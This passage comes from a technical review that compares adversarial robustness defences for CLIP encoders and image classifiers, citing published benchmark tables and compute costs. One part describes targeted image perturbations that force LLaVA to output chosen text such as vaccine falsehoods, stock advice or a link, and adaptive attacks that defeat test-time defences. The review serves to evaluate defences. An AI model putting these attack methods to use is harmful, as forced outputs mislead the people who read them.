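| FARE, VQAv2 | 38.0% | 26.3% | 29.8% | 21.4% |

The older attack nearly destroyed the undefended system but overstated FARE's caption score by a factor of more than two, so breaking the original model doesn't show that an attack is strong enough to test a defended one. The staged attack took 40 minutes on average, compared with more than five hours for the older attack.

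Malik and colleagues independently tested FARE in LLaVA at 4/255 and got similar results to Schlarmann and colleagues, about 6 points lower on COCO and 2 points lower on VQAv2.

A more dangerous attacker might want the model to write a particular sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six, including false claims about vaccines, advice to sell stocks and a link to a website, and attacked 25 images with each. An attack succeeded only if LLaVA's output contained the exact text. With the original CLIP, all 150 attacks succeeded at both 2/255 and 4/255. With the four robust encoders, none succeeded at 2/255. At 4/255, five succeeded with TeCoA trained at 2/255, three with FARE trained at 2/255, and none with either encoder trained at 4/255.

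These attacks ran for 10,000 steps. With only 500 steps at 2/255, the success rate on the undefended LLaVA fell from 100% to 59.3%, so a shorter attack would have made it look partly robust.

None of the 150 attempts succeeded, which is strong evidence that the attack can rarely, if ever, force exact text, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. An attempt counted as a success only if the caption contained the exact target text, so other wrong captions counted as failures. The staged attack lowered FARE's COCO score in LLaVA from 102.4 to 40.9 at 4/255, so an attacker can still make LLaVA's descriptions much worse without controlling its words.

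Schlarmann and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between encoders. They altered COCO images at 4/255 to fool systems with the original CLIP, then gave those images to systems with other encoders. The table shows the caption scores.

| Images made to fool | System tested | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | OpenFlamingo | 79.7 | 66.9 | 74.1 |
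| OpenFlamingo | OpenFlamingo | 1.1 | 69.9 | 79.9 |
| LLaVA | OpenFlamingo | 8.3 | 65.0 | 75.7 |
| No attack | LLaVA | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | 25.5 | 93.5 | 108.8 |
| LLaVA | LLaVA | 3.1 | 95.7 | 105.3 |

The altered images fooled both systems that use the original CLIP, even though their language models differ, but barely affected the robust encoders. Some scores are higher than those without an attack, probably because the attacked images are a sample of 500. For FARE, transferred images did far less harm than a direct attack, as expected. The reverse would have suggested that the gradients were unhelpful to the direct attack. But all the transferred images came from undefended systems. Images made to fool TeCoA would be a harder test for FARE, because the two encoders may share weaknesses that the original CLIP lacks.

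### Independent reruns

The best check on published results is a comparison in which someone other than the developers trains or attacks the models. In a March 2025 paper on a test-time defence, Xing and colleagues trained TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE under one protocol. They attacked each with ten steps of PGD and with CW, which uses a loss based on the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong one. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked Mao and colleagues' original TeCoA checkpoint. Khodabandeh and colleagues retrained FARE as a baseline for LORE. The 2026 paper on DAFT reports results for all three methods retrained on COCO, but two of its researchers had also developed PMG-AFT, so its results are independent only for TeCoA and FARE.

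The table gives average robust accuracy on datasets outside the training set. In the rows for Schlarmann and colleagues, the FARE model is their own.

| Tested by | Training data and limit | Attack | Attack limit | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 1/255 | 26.54% | 28.76% | 20.00% |
| Xing and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CW, 10 steps | 1/255 | 26.09% | 27.62% | 20.86% |
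| Xing and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 4/255 | 6.51% | 7.03% | 1.50% |
| Xing and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, 4/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 4/255 | 10.03% | 10.70% | 3.67% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ImageNet, 1/255 | AutoAttack's first two | 1/255 | 38.2% | – | 38.0% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ImageNet, 1/255 | AutoAttack's first two | 4/255 | 9.8% | – | 2.9% |
| Khodabandeh and colleagues | ImageNet, 1/255 | AutoAttack's first two | 1/255 | – | – | 35.6% |
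| Khodabandeh and colleagues | ImageNet, 1/255 | AutoAttack's first two | 4/255 | – | – | 1.8% |
| DAFT paper | COCO, 4/255 | AutoAttack's first two | 2/255 | 26.9% | 26.5% | 37.7% |
| DAFT paper | COCO, 4/255 | AutoAttack's first two | 4/255 | 16.5% | 16.8% | 21.6% |

Only numbers in the same row are directly comparable, because the groups used different test sets and training recipes. PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA in robustness is much smaller than its developers first reported. They found a 7.6-point lead under AutoAttack, but it is at most 2.2 points in Xing and colleagues' tests, and the two methods are level in the DAFT paper.

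Whether FARE or TeCoA is more robust depends on the experiment. FARE trails TeCoA by 6.5 points in Xing and colleagues' PGD test at 1/255, matches it in Schlarmann and colleagues' test at the same limit, and leads it by 5 to 11 points in the DAFT paper. Differences in training probably explain part of this. When training at 1/255, Xing and colleagues used two attack steps of 1/255, while Schlarmann and colleagues used ten steps. If Xing and colleagues kept their settings for training at 4/255, an attack could move a pixel by at most 2/255 from its starting value, so much of the allowed range never appeared in training.

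A two-step attack may be especially weak for FARE because the gradient of FARE's loss is zero at the clean image when fine-tuning begins. Starting from a random point avoids this problem, but the attack still has only two steps to find a harmful change.

Xing and colleagues' accuracies are also upper bounds, since ten steps of PGD or CW are weaker than AutoAttack. At a perturbation limit of 1/255, their attacks left the original CLIP with 2.70% accuracy under PGD and 3.54% under CW. Schlarmann and colleagues' two attacks left a ViT-B/32 with 0.3% at the same limit, on similar but not identical datasets. The difference is small for the undefended model, but it can be much larger for a defended one, as the older attack on OpenFlamingo showed.

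## Is it better than cheaper ways to keep clean accuracy?

A frozen clean teacher works better than training for less robustness, the alternative that takes the least compute. On CIFAR-10, however, extra training images helped more than a teacher did, and running a clean and a robust network side by side keeps more clean accuracy if users have the compute for both. For CLIP, some defences that need no training look far better than any fine-tuned encoder, but only against attacks that don't take those defences into account.

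### Two scores for the trade-off

Any method can raise clean accuracy by giving up robustness, so a fair score has to include both. One of the two scores Suzuki and colleagues use for ARREST is the sum of clean and robust accuracy, which is twice the accuracy a network would have if an attacker altered half of its images. On CIFAR-10, ARREST's sum is 0.04 percentage points higher than LBGAT's. With 10,000 test images, each tested clean and attacked, that is 4 more correct answers out of 20,000.

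The sum doesn't show how much the best choice depends on the share of images under attack. The undefended WideResNet has 95.37% clean accuracy and no robustness, and ARREST is more accurate overall only when attackers alter more than about 9% of images. Above about 50%, LBGAT is more accurate than ARREST.

The other score, ARDist, measures how far a method lies from a curve fitted to published results. For CIFAR-10 the curve gives the typical AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for a clean accuracy of x per cent:

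$$c(x) = 9.877\cdot 10^{-5}\,x^3 - 0.3922\,x^2 + 63.82\,x - 2600$$

ARREST's point is (90.24, 50.20), and the nearest point on the curve is about (87.03, 48.75). The distance between them is √(3.21² + 1.45²) = 3.52. Methods below the curve get a negative score.

The curve becomes steeper as clean accuracy rises. One more point of clean accuracy lowers robustness by about 0.7 points at 85% clean accuracy and by about 4.4 points at 90%. ARDist therefore gives more weight to high clean accuracy than the sum does, as the table's results for SAL, an older method, show.

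| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Sum | ARDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | 131.18 | −1.50 |
| SAL | 91.51% | 34.22% | 125.73 | 0.50 |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 138.00 | 1.18 |
| S²O | 85.67% | 54.10% | 139.77 | 2.41 |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.18% | 140.40 | 2.71 |
| ARREST | 90.24% | 50.20% | 140.44 | 3.52 |

A fitted curve shows whether a method does better than published methods typically do, but not whether another method beats it. Of the 22 earlier methods used to fit the CIFAR-10 curve, 13 lie above it. The result also depends on which methods are included in the fit. The CIFAR-100 fit includes one method with 73.94% clean accuracy and 0.04% under AutoAttack, and another with 69.51% and 2.80%. These two lower the curve near ARREST and LBGAT, which inflates their scores (7.17 and 6.64).

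A simpler baseline randomly chooses, for each image, whether an undefended network or a robust one classifies it. To match ARREST's clean accuracy with LBGAT as the robust network, the undefended network has to classify 28% of the images, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 37%. ARREST's robust accuracy is 50.20%, so it does much better than randomly mixing these two networks.

### Training for less robustness

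The simplest way to keep clean accuracy is to lower the weight of the matching term in TRADES. Suzuki and colleagues plotted TRADES at weights of 0.5, 1 and 6, and ARREST had higher clean accuracy at the same robustness on both CIFAR datasets. LBGAT's developers also reported CIFAR-100 results for TRADES with a weight of 1. These were 10.7 points below ARREST in clean accuracy and 2.1 points below it in AutoAttack accuracy, at a perturbation limit just under ARREST's 8/255.

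A method without a teacher can also beat TRADES with a lower weight on its robustness term. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) presents DBAT, which treats the attacked images of each class as a separate class. On CIFAR-10, lowering the TRADES weight couldn't match DBAT's clean accuracy without losing almost all robustness under AutoAttack.

Training can also vary the perturbation limit. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws a random limit for each training example, with zero (a clean image) the most likely. In one version, a WideResNet-28-10 had 94.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and robust accuracy of 69.40% at 4/255 and 48.27% at 8/255. That is 4 points more clean accuracy and 2 points less robustness than ARREST, with a smaller network. But the table doesn't name the attack, and a weak one could inflate robustness by several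 points.

For CLIP, the equivalent is to train TeCoA at a smaller limit. In tests by FARE's developers on 13 datasets, FARE trained at 4/255 still beat TeCoA trained at 2/255, by 1.1 points on clean images, 2.3 points under attack at 2/255, and 5.4 points under attack at 4/255.

### Averaging the weights of two networks

A fine-tuned network has the same architecture as the original, so anyone who has both can average them weight by weight:

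$$\theta_w = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + w\,\theta_{\text{robust}}$$

Setting w to 0 gives the original network and setting it to 1 gives the robust one. Averaging needs no further training, only a few tests to choose w. It has a chance of working because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, whereas averaging two networks that started from different random weights may produce a useless network.

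Wang and colleagues compared PMG-AFT with this kind of averaging on CLIP, and PMG-AFT had higher clean and robust accuracy. But their plot has only one point for each method. Averaging gives a different network for every w, and another value might have done better. The robust accuracies also probably come from the paper's weak PGD attack, so the plot is weak evidence against averaging.

*Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) shows that averaging fine-tuned copies of one robust classifier can balance different kinds of robustness. Each copy is fine-tuned for one or a few epochs against a different type of attack. Because every copy comes from a robust network, the results don't show how well averaging a robust network with an undefended one would work.

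### Extra training data

Suzuki and colleagues also trained ARREST on CIFAR-10 plus extra images that Carmon and colleagues had collected and labelled with an ordinary classifier. Suzuki and colleagues compared it with robust self-training, which trains adversarially from scratch on the same images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ARREST, no extra images | 90.24% | 50.20% |
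| Robust self-training | 91.62% | 54.81% |
| ARREST with the extra images | 93.17% | 55.73% |

Robust self-training, which uses extra images, beats the original ARREST on both clean and robust accuracy, so the extra images helped more than the teacher. With the same images, ARREST beat robust self-training by 1.55 points of clean accuracy and 0.92 of robust accuracy. Without them, its lead over adversarial training from scratch was 3.10 and 6.16 points, so the teacher seems to add less when data are plentiful. No run with the extra images isolates the teacher's effect from those of the noisy images and the pretrained starting point.

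Synthetic images can improve results much further. The CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench, a much larger network trained with them, has about the same clean accuracy as ARREST trained with extra data, but its robust accuracy is 18 points higher. However, Suzuki and colleagues point out that extra examples often make training prohibitively slow.

### Mixing two networks at test time

Instead of training one network to imitate another, a user can run both and mix their class probabilities:

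$$f(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x)$$

Here g is an accurate, undefended network, h is a robust one and α is at least one half. An attacker can control g completely and make it give all its probability to a wrong class, which takes 1 − α from the correct class's lead. If h gives the correct class a lead of m over every other class, the mixture stays correct whenever

$$m > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

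With α = 0.8, the lead has to exceed 0.25. On clean images, g can correct h's mistakes when h isn't very confident about them. Mixing therefore works best if the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

*MixedNUTS* (2024) increases this difference by applying a nonlinear function to the robust network's logits. The function's three parameters come from a grid search, so neither network needs more training. Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method, trains a small extra network that sets α for each image. The table compares both with the current RobustBench leaders.

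| Data and limit | MixedNUTS, clean | MixedNUTS, robust | Adaptive smoothing, clean | Adaptive smoothing, robust | Leader, clean | Leader, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.19% | 69.71% | 95.23% | 68.06% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 83.08% | 41.80% | 85.21% | 38.72% | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 81.48% | 58.50% | – | – | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The leaders' robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack, and MixedNUTS's with attacks adapted to the mixture. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 7.9 points more clean accuracy than the leader and 0.9 points less robust accuracy, a better trade-off than most training methods give.

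The CIFAR-10 mixture runs two networks for every prediction. It has 499.5 million weights, roughly ten times as many as the WideResNet-34-10 in ARREST's tests, mainly because both networks are large. A distilled student needs its teacher only during training. A student and its frozen teacher could also form a mixture, which might recover some of the clean accuracy that distillation doesn't.

Mixing works better for classifiers than for encoders. The argument above depends on the fact that a probability can't exceed 1, which limits the harm the undefended network can do. Embeddings have no such limit, so if LLaVA received the average of two encoders' embeddings, an attacker could still move that average a long way by attacking the undefended encoder.

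### Counterattacks on CLIP

Xing and colleagues leave CLIP's weights unchanged and defend it with a test-time counterattack (TTC). TTC relies on the fact that a little random noise moves the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean images. It adds such noise to an image and measures how far the embedding moves relative to its length. If the movement is 0.2 or more, TTC treats the image as clean and stops. Otherwise, it runs a few PGD steps within 4/255 to push the embedding as far as possible from where it was, in the hope of undoing the attack.

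On 16 datasets, TTC kept 59.75% clean accuracy, 1.76 points less than the original CLIP, and reached 39.17% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255. It beat FARE and PMG-AFT on both measures in the same tests. Adding TTC to FARE raised FARE's robust accuracy by 13.85 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

These attacks assumed that the attacker knew CLIP's weights but didn't know about the counterattack. Xing and colleagues describe an adaptive attack, which takes the counterattack into account, but report no results for it. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on TTC and on its own defence, which corrects an image's embedding by comparing it with those of rotated and flipped copies. The table gives averages over the paper's six datasets, calculated from the individual results because some printed averages don't match them. The fine-tuned encoders, which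 Xing and colleagues trained at 4/255, add no step at test time, so ordinary PGD already attacks the whole defence.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | Strongest adaptive attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 32.5% | 6.8% | – |
| PMG-AFT | 34.1% | 7.6% | – |
| FARE | 43.8% | 3.3% | – |
| TTC | 54.7% | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| ATAC | 57.3% | 79.7% | 7.7% |

The adaptive attack on TTC looks for changes that keep the embedding in place during the counterattack, and it removes nearly all of TTC's robustness. Ordinary PGD can also remove much of it with more steps. In *TTP* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, TTC averaged 6.8% accuracy against 100 steps of PGD at 4/255.

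ATAC's 79.7% accuracy under attack was suspicious because it is higher than its clean accuracy. An attacker who can leave an image unchanged should never make a classifier more accurate. Su and Balogh found that ordinary PGD pushes the embedding directly away from the correct class, so the direction of the push reveals that class. ATAC is about as robust as PMG-AFT under adaptive attack and has 23 points more clean accuracy, which makes it the more serious rival. But the fine-tuned encoders were tested with only ten PGD steps, and the adaptive results seem to come from a few hundred images per dataset.

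### What each option costs

Test-time defences save training time but make every prediction slower. Su and Balogh measured 3.63 seconds per 1,000 images for plain CLIP, 20.67 for TTC and 18.41 for ATAC on one GPU. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned PMG-AFT for ten epochs of 849 seconds each on two GPUs. If the GPUs are about equally fast, TTC has used more computing time than PMG-AFT's fine-tuning after roughly a million images.

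An epoch of TeCoA took 551 seconds, and PMG-AFT's extra terms make training 54% slower. The teacher accounts for only part of this slowdown, because the other added term needs the student's output on the clean image. An epoch of ordinary fine-tuning took 234 seconds, so TeCoA took about 2.4 times as long. With ten attack steps, the ratio should have been much higher unless loading the images took up most of the time, so the timed runs may have used fewer steps.

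The teacher's share of the compute shrinks as the attack gets longer. FARE runs ten attack steps per image, and the teacher adds a single forward pass, a few per cent of the total. All of FARE's fine-tuning takes about 0.2% as much compute as CLIP's original training.

ARREST can take less compute than adversarial training from scratch. It uses 100 ordinary epochs and 20 adversarial ones. If an adversarial epoch takes eleven times as much compute as an ordinary one, ARREST's total is equivalent to about 320 ordinary epochs, compared with 1,100 for 100 adversarial epochs from scratch. The teacher's forward passes add a little to ARREST's total.

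CLIP can also be trained on attacked images from the beginning, but this takes far more computation than FARE. CLIP's original training took 12.8 billion passes. Repeating it with only two attack steps per image would triple that to about 38 billion, more than a thousand times what FARE needs. In the tests by Malik and colleagues, the best LLaVA with an encoder trained this way scored more than twice as high as LLaVA with FARE on captions for attacked images, but slightly lower on clean ones.
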